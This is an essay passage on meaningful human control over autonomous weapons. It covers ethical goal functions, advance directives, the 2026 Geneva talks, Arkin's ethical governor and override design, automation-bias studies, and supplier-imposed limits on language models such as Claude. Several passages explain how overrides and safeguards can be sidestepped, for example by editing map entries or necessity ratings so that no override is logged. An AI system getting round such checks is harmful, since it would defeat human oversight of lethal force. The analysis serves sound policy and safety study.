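In *Telling Autonomous Systems What to Do* (2018), Peter Werkhoven, Leon Kester and Mark Neerincx, researchers in the Netherlands, argue that procedures written in advance cannot cover every situation, because the possible combinations of events multiply too fast. They propose that people instead tell the machine how good or bad each outcome would be and let it work out the action. They call this list of values a goal function, and it can include rules and constraints as well as moral values. In later work, Kester and other colleagues write about "ethical goal functions" and propose that representatives of society set the machine's values while engineers decide how it pursues them.

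The process has four steps. People assign a worth to each outcome that matters. Engineers build a model that predicts what each action would lead to. People then watch the system's choices in simulation and correct the values if they dislike what they see. In the field, the machine calculates the following for every available action and takes the one with the highest result:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × worth of that outcome)

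The convoy and the taxi from Arkin's scenario show what changes. Suppose people value the destruction of the convoy at 10 and each civilian death at −10, and that the bomb would certainly kill two people in the taxi:

| Action | Chance of destroying the convoy | Civilian deaths | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the guided bomb | 90% | 2 | 9 − 20 = −11 |
| Fire four missiles | 59% | 0 | 5.9 |
| Hold fire | 0% | 0 | 0 |

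The machine fires the missiles, an option that Arkin's search never reached. If people had valued a death at −1, the bomb would have scored 7 and won. With a death valued at −10, the bomb wins only if the convoy is worth more than about 65. So a valuable enough target can outweigh any number of deaths, unless people add a ban that the sum cannot override.

Human control over such a weapon consists of setting the numbers in its goal function and checking them. An officer could agree with every number and still be appalled by an attack that follows from them. The officer may need to watch hundreds of simulated attacks to learn what a goal function will do, whereas the commander of the unmanned boat can read the whole order in a few minutes. The simulations must also resemble the war, since people can correct only the mistakes they see.

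### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems to cover times when a person could not usefully decide. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

Devitt describes three situations in which people struggle to oversee a system while it operates. The members of a swarm make too many decisions in parallel for anyone to follow. A missile defence system acts faster than a person can react. An underwater vehicle on a long patrol does so little that the person monitoring it gets bored and stops paying attention. Devitt writes that training can speed up some ethical reactions, but that nobody can speed up slow, reflective reasoning. People therefore have to do any such reasoning about these systems at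 another time.

Her proposal runs in this order:

1. Commanders and staff work with the system through development, exercises and trials until they know how it behaves.
2. They replay its decisions at a human pace. Simulation slows down a fast system, speeds up a slow one and breaks the behaviour of a swarm into parts that people can judge.
3. People with the authority to do so consult experts and, under no time pressure, select the actions the system may take.
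4. They record these actions as an explicit contract, with clear lines of accountability.
5. After an incident, legal investigators examine the contract.

The second step is the most valuable because it makes the people who set the limits watch what those limits lead to, which a staff officer who types a number into a table may never do. Devitt offers a method but does not specify the legal requirements or operational limits for any particular weapon, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

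The comparison with medicine has three weak points. A patient makes decisions about her own body, while the people in the taxi have not agreed to anything. A doctor at the bedside can notice that the patient never meant her directive for the situation at hand, but on a mission without a radio link, nobody can make that check during the attack. A patient who wakes up can also revoke her directive, while a commander who has second thoughts after launch may be unable to reach the weapon.

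Devitt's own account of responsibility limits the directive further. She writes that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. The people who write a directive would therefore be responsible for what the replays showed them and for anything else they should have expected. If the weapon did something none of them could have anticipated, investigators could identify them from the contract but could not blame them for the outcome.

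### Tracking and tracing

All these proposals need a test of whether an action that nobody was steering still counts as under human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will and moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and is their own. Compulsive hand-washing does not respond to reasons, because the washer would carry on after his hands were clean, while someone who washed because his hands were dirty would stop.

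For machines, this becomes two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or the facts change, the behaviour changes too.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

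Neither condition requires a person to watch the weapon, so the test appeals to supporters of ethics modules. A weapon can also fail the test with a person at the controls, if that person does not know what the weapon is doing.

Suppose a staff officer fills in the necessity table for a province in March and rates enemy supply convoys at 2 out of 5. In August, an aircraft with Arkin's governor finds three trucks in that province, followed closely by a taxi.

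If a crowded bus pulls up beside the taxi, the governor estimates the harm again and blocks the attack because the harm now exceeds what a rating of 2 permits. It responds to the officer's wish to spare civilians as well as its sensors allow. But suppose the garrison that the trucks used to supply surrendered in July. Commanders would now have little reason to destroy the trucks and none to kill a taxi driver in the process, but the aircraft would still drop the bomb because the rating is still 2. The governor tracks reasons that its designers connected to a sensor, but when a planner has turned a reason into a fixed number, someone has to update that number when circumstances change. Whether the module satisfies the tracking condition in August therefore depends partly on how well staff keep the ratings up to date.

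Tracing is a bigger problem because it requires one person who understands what the system may do. Here, three people knew nearly everything between them, but each understood only part. The staff officer knew the law and the province but probably did not know that the software tries the most destructive weapon first. The engineer who designed the search knew that but had never heard of the province. The commander who launched the aircraft relied on both of them and assumed that the rating was current.

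An armed force could fix much of this with little effort. It could make every rating lapse after a week unless the commander who launches the weapon confirms it, and it could require that commander to watch a simulation of how the module would use the rating. The August commander would then have a reason to ask about the garrison, and investigators would know whom to question. These steps would take staff time, and some commanders would confirm the ratings without reviewing them.

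Writing the rules more carefully would not remove one difficulty with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test. The officer in March, the commander in August, the lawyers and the public may all have different reasons, and somebody must decide whose reasons are relevant. A module could track a commander's reasons perfectly even if the commander cared nothing for taxi drivers. Matthias's suspicion that armies will program a morality that favours their own side applies as much to the choice of whose reasons are relevant as to the table.

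### A rule about convoys and a decision about this convoy

A person who writes a rule that convoys must be attacked has made a decision about a class of objects. Critics deny that this is also a decision to attack the three particular trucks a robot later finds on a road. Speed cameras work on a similar principle. Lawmakers set the limit, the camera measures the speed, and a fine goes out without anyone having decided to fine that particular driver. Few people object, because the driver can appeal to a human afterwards, which is impossible for someone a robot has killed.

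Defenders can answer that commanders have always attacked things they couldn't see. A battery may shell a wood because a report places enemy troops there, and nobody calls the shells autonomous. But the battery commander knows which wood the shells will hit and when, to within a minute or so. A rule about convoys specifies the place and time of an attack less precisely, and the longer it stays in force, the less its author can know about the situations in which it will be applied.

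Simple arithmetic shows how fast this knowledge can decay. Let h be the chance that, in any given hour, something happens that would have changed the planner's mind, such as refugees setting out along the road. If that chance is the same every hour, then:

probability that the plan still fits after t hours = (1 − h)^t

If h, the chance that the plan stops fitting the situation in any given hour, has an illustrative value of 2%, the plan has a 98% chance of still fitting after an hour, about 62% after a day and about 3% after a week. Over the open ocean h might be tiny, and in a town under siege it could be far higher than 2%. A module reduces the risk by checking the facts it can sense just before the attack, so h should count only the changes that its sensors and rules would miss. Even so, limiting how long a weapon may search does more for human control than adding more rules, because it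 keeps the attack close to the time when a person last thought about it.

Asaro's deeper objection, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), is that the law of war presupposes human judgement before someone is killed. He compares killing in war with a trial. Software that convicted people would deny them due process even if its verdicts were accurate, because the law requires a person to weigh the evidence and interpret the rules in the case at hand. The comparison is strained where the law lets soldiers kill an enemy simply because he is an enemy soldier, without a hearing. It works better for proportionality and surrender, where somebody has to interpret a particular situation. A supporter of advance rules will reply that people exercised judgement when they wrote the rules, but on Asaro's view they judged a description of a situation rather than the situation itself.

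Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three roles, and rules written before the mission fill some better than others. People should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, answer for unlawful attacks, and ensure that moral agents, not machines, make decisions about life and death. A signed directive can help considerably with accountability. Asaro and his opponents dispute whether it keeps life-and-death decisions with moral agents. It is least useful as a fail-safe, because the module that applies the rules may be the part that has failed. For this reason, among others, Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to choose or approve targets by default, and would allow exceptions only from a list that states have agreed on.

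In 2025 the philosopher Nathan Wood, who defended autonomous weapons against the objection about distinction, also asked whether such systems extend human will or replace it. A rifle clearly extends the will of the person who fires it, as does a guided missile that hits the tank its crew selected. The Harpy is harder to classify. Its users want to destroy enemy radars in a certain area, so if it dives on one, it does what they wanted even though none of them knew that radar existed. But if the radar is on the roof of a school, the attack does not extend their will.

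It therefore seems a mistake to look for one answer for all autonomous weapons. A rule extends its author's will only to cases that the author had in mind or would have recognised at once. In all other cases, the weapon acts without human control. An order to attack "enemy warships in this strait tonight" leaves few such cases, while "enemy convoys in this province until further notice" leaves a great many. The ethics module will nevertheless apply the second order as readily as the first.

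### The definition that states agreed in Geneva

Governments have been arguing over the same distinction. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus. A group of their experts worked for three years on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the 128 parties reached consensus on 4 September 2026.

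GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Under that draft, setting a weapon's target parameters in advance does not exclude it from the definition. This affects every proposal discussed here, because a government could not load a weapon with human rules and then declare it no longer autonomous.

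Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, clarified the definition a few hours before the adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended it for. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

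That is close to the distinction between naming a category of target, as an officer does by writing "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and choosing a specific group, as an officer does by identifying three trucks and sending a missile after them. The ICRC had urged states to keep the definition in the July draft and not to narrow it, because the rest of the text builds on it.

### What the text requires of people

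A weapon that meets the definition is not thereby forbidden. The text asks for human control and judgement, and the July draft spelled this out in its paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, lists several components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of the weapon is lawful and ethical
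- limits on scale, types of target, time, space and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

People can supply most of these components before launch. The limits on time and space would answer much of the objection about changing circumstances, and a well-kept directive could record them. The third component would rule out some designs, such as Musandu's safety switch, which was meant to learn new targets by observation. Arkin's governor would satisfy it more easily, since its rules come from people. The last component differs because deactivating a weapon is control during the attack.

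The adopted version affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, and the text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

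Several of these cuts remove what makes rules written in advance credible as human control. Engineers settle the order of a weapon search or the meaning of "near" during development, and these choices may decide who dies. A text on human control that doesn't mention development barely covers them. Without explainability and traceability, it also sets a weaker requirement than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since a commander can hardly answer for a module whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

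The useful requirement that people understand the weapon survived in a weaker form. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch said when he introduced a revised draft on 3 September that it is difficult to ensure that people understand such a weapon, so the text would instead ensure that it *can* be understood. Presenting the adopted report a week later, he again described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". The tracing condition also accepts a person who is only in a position to understand, but it requires that person to be identifiable, so a manual that somebody could have read is a poor substitute.

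The wording may leave another gap. Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In a later presentation, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch spoke of how "such control and human judgment is exercised". A manufacturer's lawyer could argue from this word order that software may supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgment. Human Rights Watch reads the text as requiring both from people, which is surely how most delegations meant it.

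Turkey came closest to defending advance rules as sufficient. Before the adoption, it stated for the record its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that a sub-paragraph then numbered 36(d) allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. The chair agreed to record the statement, which is not binding on anyone else.

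Turkey has a good case on the first point. Nobody directly controls a torpedo throughout its run, and Devitt's idea of command is similar, in that people answer for a system without constantly directing it. "Self-protection" is more troubling than navigation, which rarely kills anyone, because a machine that protects itself may shoot at whatever its software classifies as a threat. An armed force that authorised self-defence in the mission parameters would give up the advantage Arkin sees in a machine that can hold its fire even at risk to itself.

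Russia and Austria both joined the consensus, but a week later they took different positions on human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned against a multitude of national interpretations.

### Two more years to develop an instrument

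The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject there, had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028 and fifteen negotiating days in each of the two years. Seven countries wanted the draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations.

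Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

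The experts are due to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. Anews notes that this could include a binding protocol, which any single government can still block. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime, but it does not specify how old a rating may be when an aircraft acts on it, or whether the commander who launches the aircraft must have read the rules on board.

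## The operator who can overrule the module

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe the responsibility advisor, a program Arkin's group wrote to make sure that whoever launches a robot has read its rules. It runs before the mission and also handles overrides, in which an operator reverses the module's decision.

The program is partly a response to Robert Sparrow, who had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for a decision the machine made. Arkin and colleagues think the problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at every step, before anything goes wrong.

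### What the operator reads and signs

The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved, and can rehearse it in simulation.
3. The program shows the obligations to attack one at a time, in plain text. The operator confirms each one and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws that apply.
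4. The program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

In the full design, the system would also explain how the robot establishes military necessity, decides who is a combatant and keeps force proportionate. It would show similar past missions with the verdicts of expert ethicists, and the operator would have to confirm having read them.

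The emphasis on obligations is sensible, since they are the orders to attack. But a click doesn't prove that the operator understood what they were accepting. Even an operator who reads every screen carefully could be wrong about what the robot will attack. In the system Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, the advisor displays each rule's written description, but the governor tests only the logical condition. In the rule on cultural sites, the description and the condition don't match.

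To test the prototype, an experimenter played a naive user who logged on for two missions. For the funeral in the cemetery, the program displayed both the duty to attack the targets and the ban on attacking them near cultural property. The other mission re-created footage of an Apache helicopter firing on three men laying a bomb, after which the pilot was told to kill the one who was wounded. The program displayed the rules that protect prisoners and the wounded. The text was right in both missions. The researchers said they were running experiments on whether people who read it obey the law of war more often, but they reported no results.

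### Stopping an attack that the governor permits

An operator can stop an attack alone and immediately from the console. Arkin and colleagues compare this override to an emergency stop and require no code or explanation beforehand. This kind of override adds a human safeguard to the machine's own. If the operator stops a lawful attack by mistake, the target escapes, which can lead to soldiers' deaths later, but the stopped attack kills no civilians. The override needs a working radio link, a view of the target and enough time to react.

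The published logic has a flaw because it uses the same override to stop an attack and to allow one. The weapon may fire if either the governor permits the attack or the operator has overridden the governor, but not both.

| Governor | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | No | Cannot fire |
| Forbids | Yes | Can fire |
| Permits | No | Can fire |
| Permits | Yes | Cannot fire |

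Suppose the governor permits an attack on a convoy and the operator overrides it to stop the attack. A moment later a bus pulls up, and the governor withdraws its permission too. The override now reverses a refusal, and on a literal reading of the table the weapon can fire, although the operator and the governor both want it to hold fire. The stricter procedure for allowing attacks would catch this only if the software checked again which way the switch was working. Separate controls would be safer:

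may fire = (governor permits OR two people have released the attack) AND NOT operator has stopped it

### Allowing an attack that the governor forbids

The opposite override removes the machine's safeguard. Arkin's group takes the justification for it from Michael Walzer, who held that a statesman or soldier might break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and would have to bear the guilt. The researchers reserve that decision for people and make it slow:

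1. The operator sees each prohibition that the attack would violate, with an explanation, any relevant expert opinion and, on request, the law itself.
2. The operator ticks off each violation separately.
3. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, each send their own code.
4. The system records the override and notifies higher authorities at once. The message also goes to military lawyers and to international authorities.

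If the operator controls the weapon directly, the system still warns them before a shot that would break a rule, and they have to pull the trigger a second time to fire.

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against this override and add that "it may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the system could err only by not firing. Their case for robots also supports omitting it, because an override returns the decision to somebody who may feel fear or anger. For example, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, the combat system of the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

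Commanders would also have honest reasons to overrule the governor. Suppose the map marks a clinic that closed a month ago, and the enemy is now firing a mortar from its yard. The governor blocks the strike because its information is out of date. A commander could overrule it without claiming a right to break the law. Correcting the map and running the governor's check again would be better, because all its other rules would still apply.

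That remedy also gives operators a way around the override procedure, though. Someone who deletes a hospital from the map, or raises a convoy's importance from 2 to 5, can turn a refusal into a permission without using the override, so no second person sends a code and no lawyer receives a message. An armed force that wants a meaningful record of overrides would have to record these changes too, and require a second signature whenever one of them permits an attack that the governor has just blocked.

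### Four arrangements and a stretcher

How much an override matters depends on who makes the final decision. For example, three medics near the front line might be lifting a wounded soldier on a stretcher into the back of a pickup truck after dark, while a fourth person holds up a drip bag. The law protects them all, but a drone's thermal camera shows only four figures lifting something long, who could be a mortar crew with their weapon.

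**The module can only veto.** An officer chooses the target and orders the strike, and the module can block it. If the officer notices the drip bag, he or she doesn't order the strike. If the officer misses it but the module recognises the stretcher, the module stops the missile. Galliott and Scholz's MinAI works like this. In a way, a commercial language model that refuses to help with an attack does too, though its supplier sets the limits.

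**The drone can fire once the module clears the strike.** Arkin's governor works this way. If the software mistakes the stretcher for a mortar, the medics will die unless a supervisor happens to be watching, has a link to the drone and reacts in time.

**A person must approve each attack.** The software finds the group, the module clears the attack and the operator gets a request. As with the veto, the medics die only if the operator and the module both make a mistake. The operator's mistake could be more likely here, because an officer who chooses the target looks at the picture first, while an operator who approves a request may see the words "mortar crew, attack permitted" before looking at anything else.

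The module only advises, so the operator is free to attack against its advice. If the module recognises the stretcher, its warning may save the medics, but the operator may also dismiss it, as the crew of the *Vincennes* dismissed theirs.

| Arrangement | Only the person recognises the stretcher | Only the module recognises the stretcher |
|---|---|---|
| Module can only veto | No attack | No attack |
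| Module's clearance is enough | Attack, unless a supervisor intervenes in time | No attack |
| Person approves each attack | No attack, unless the person defers to the module | No attack |
| Module only advises | No attack, unless the person defers to the module | Attack, if the person rejects the advice |

If neither recognises it, the drone attacks under all four. The one advantage of advice alone is that a mistaken module can't stop an attack on a real mortar crew. An armed force that fears losing such targets will prefer advice alone, and one that fears its own soldiers' mistakes should prefer the veto.

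The words "unless the person defers" carry a lot of weight in the table. Let m be the share of protected groups that the module wrongly clears, h the share that an operator judging alone would wrongly approve, and d the chance that an operator who has judged correctly gives way when the module disagrees. If the two make their mistakes independently, then with approval required:

share of protected groups attacked = m × (h + (1 − h) × d)

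If m is 10% and h is 20%, both invented values, a drone without an operator attacks 10% of the protected groups it finds. An operator who never gives way to the software reduces this to 2%, one who gives way in a tenth of disagreements reduces it to just under 3%, and one who gives way in two-thirds of them reduces it only to about 7%. The true figures would be worse, since darkness or a bad camera angle can mislead the operator and the software at the same time. Still, most of the value of human approval depends on d, and psychologists have tried to measure something close to it.

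### How often people give way

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave people a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol. They decided whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's.

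The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory with 135 people and then online with 423:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct afterwards, when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants ended up less accurate than chance. They had been right about two times in three at first, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants deferred to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box in 65.1% of disagreements, and to an expressive humanoid in 67.9%. They were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

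These rates probably overstate what a trained operator would do. The task tested memory of a picture that had vanished, and participants didn't learn during the mission whether their answers were right. Someone who is only 55% confident has some reason to listen to a partner, and the participants couldn't know that theirs was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't resemble real target identification. But an operator looking at four blurred figures in the dark may not feel much more certain, and may never find out who they were.

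People deferred less often to advice when identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong. Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since random advice contradicts people about half the time, they probably changed their answer in a little under half of the rounds where the advice contradicted it.

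In the study's best-known finding, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% in the middle and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. If they are right, a short course could make an operator more deferential than no course, and the responsibility advisor checks only that a course took place. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey compares different people rather than following the same people through training. Some of the advice was also correct, so switching wasn't always a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Respondents got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, so many had little reliable judgement of their own to abandon.

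Such bias can be deadly in service. Horowitz and Kahn recall two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths, through both faulty automatic identification and a practice of relying on the automated settings.

The same researchers and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's academy, repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where careful looking could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For the subset of these rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' model predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the aid had been extensively tested, while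 the public hardly reacted.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

### Advice with an ethical label

In those experiments the machine advised on what something was. An ethics module goes further and reports that an attack is permitted, which may carry more authority. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this situation. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in command exercises with a "Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant", a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. Each cadet then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from the deaths of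 all the soldiers and no civilians, about 6 million people, to the deaths of all the civilians and no soldiers, about 4 million.

The cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant choosing the option in which all the civilians died, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot and human assistants had almost the same influence, at 49% and 48%. Next, the assistant recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

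It is uncomfortable that nearly half of a group of future officers moved towards an option that is hard to reconcile with the law of war after advice from an assistant with "ethical" in its name. But the study had no group without advice, so some of the movement may come from asking people the same question three times. Everyone also heard the two recommendations in the same order, and both advisers had the same title, so the effect of the word "ethical" is unknown. Some cadets bluntly distrusted the advice, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and few wrote that they had simply obeyed.

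None of these experiments tested advice that called an attack lawful. That is an important gap, because a soldier may feel much less able to argue with a machine about law than about ethics.

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, looked at how much control people feel when they share moral decisions with software. Health professionals assigned patients to intensive care, a ward or treatment at home during a simulated pandemic, with too few beds for everyone. They tried three ways of working with a software agent, from one in which it only advised to others that gave it more autonomy. They felt in control when they soon noticed the consequences of a decision. When the consequences came much later they felt less control and less responsible, which is a warning for weapons that apply rules fixed before launch. They also made little use of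 the agent's explanations during the task, though afterwards they called them useful.

This was an exploratory study in medicine, based largely on interviews. A feeling of control is also a doubtful measure of actual control. Holbrook's participants became about 16 percentage points more confident when a robot agreed with them, even though its answers were guesses. An operator may therefore feel especially confident about decisions that a faulty module has heavily influenced.

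### Lost skill and misplaced blame

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues that targeting software presents people as objects to be processed, and that operators who work at its pace gradually lose the habit of moral deliberation. Philosophers call this loss moral deskilling. An officer who has approved a thousand requests marked "permitted" may no longer ask what the four figures by the truck are doing.

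The experiments can't show whether relying on a module weakens an operator's moral judgement over time, because most lasted a single session and Tossell and colleagues did not measure the cadets' moral judgement before their three-month study began. The nearest evidence is a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. It found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more reliable module may therefore make its operator less likely to catch its mistakes.

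That can still be a net improvement. By the earlier formula, if engineers reduce the module's errors from 10% to 1% while the operator's deference rises from 50% to 95%, the share of protected groups attacked falls from 6% to about 1%. But the operator now prevents almost none of the remaining mistakes. If the army moves the drone to a region where medics use a different stretcher and the module's errors return to 10%, the share rises to 9.6%, because the operator still defers 95% of the time.

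The nearest human operator may then take the blame for what the technology did, despite having had little control over it. The best-known term for this is the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

Arkin's advisor could produce this result. If the drone kills the medics, investigators will find the operator's name, training date and a tick beside every obligation, but they may find nothing about the engineer who trained the recogniser on pictures without stretchers. Arkin and colleagues' design also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code, but they built only the operator's part. An operator who had a clear picture, two minutes and a stop button,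 and didn't look, still deserves part of the blame.

The incentives make matters worse, because agreeing with the module is safer for an operator's career whether it permits or forbids an attack. An operator who stops a permitted attack will have to explain that decision if the four men turn out to be a mortar crew that shells a friendly position an hour later. One who lets the attack go ahead can point to the module's clearance. An operator who releases a forbidden attack knows that the lawyers will hear of it at once.

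### Training, interfaces and time

Defenders of human control reply that training can preserve judgement, and their best evidence comes from cadets at West Point. All cadets there learn about working with AI, and they followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. But they also scored much higher during practice, with 77% correct against 52%. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for that difference statistically, but the public had taken the test three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause, and they didn't test anyone who was tired or under fire.

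Interface design might also help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. The result is encouraging, but planning meals is very different from combat. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best make people verify the machine's output independently. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values side by side, so that the operator doesn't simply follow the last recommendation.

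Operators may still defer to the module even if they write down their own judgement before seeing its verdict. Participants in the drone, aircraft and dilemma experiments all recorded their judgements first, and many changed their minds anyway. Under a stricter rule, the weapon could fire only if the operator, looking at the picture without the label, had independently called it a lawful target and the module had cleared it too. Deference then couldn't cause an attack, and with the invented figures above, the share of protected groups attacked would fall to 2%. The army would also miss more lawful targets. If the operator and the module each wrongly rejected 10% of them, together they would reject 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

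Such a rule also takes time to follow, and armies buy this kind of software largely to save time. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven Smart System, a program that helps to identify targets, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. They add that the system helped American forces to attack thousands of targets in a short period in the war against Iran. A commander could use the minutes saved on each target to let the operator look for longer, or could send the operator more targets. If requests arrive once a minute, no operator will spend two minutes on the figures by the truck. An armed force that wants to keep the operator's judgement could set a maximum number of approvals per hour. An inspector can check that limit far more easily than whether the operator thought about each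 request.

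## Language models with limits set by their suppliers

An armed force that used Arkin's governor would write the rules itself and could change them, whereas a commercial language model comes with limits set by its supplier. Such a model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text. It can answer questions, write code and, if connected to other software, carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies have used one such model, Claude, since 2024. In 2026 its maker, Anthropic, sued the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, after a dispute over two of Claude's limits.

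### Training, filters and contract terms

A supplier can limit military use of its model in three ways. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses each.

The first way suppliers set limits is through training. Engineers show the model many requests with acceptable answers, some of which are refusals, and adjust its internal numbers until it tends to answer in the same way. An officer can't open a file and find the rule behind a trained refusal, which also has no equivalent of the field that marks each of Arkin's rules as active or inactive. Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software either, and has to train a new model to replace it.

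A supplier can also add a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. On the commercial version of Claude, such safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the monitoring program only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

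The third way is a contract in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. No software checks whether the customer keeps the promise. The court called the limits on the department's use "purely contractual" because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly what the department did with the model.

| Kind of limit | Can an officer read it? | Who can switch it off? | What happens when a request breaks it? |
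|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in Arkin's governor | Yes, including the condition that the software tests | The armed force | The governor blocks the attack |
| Training | No, an officer can only try out requests | The supplier, by training another model | The model usually refuses |
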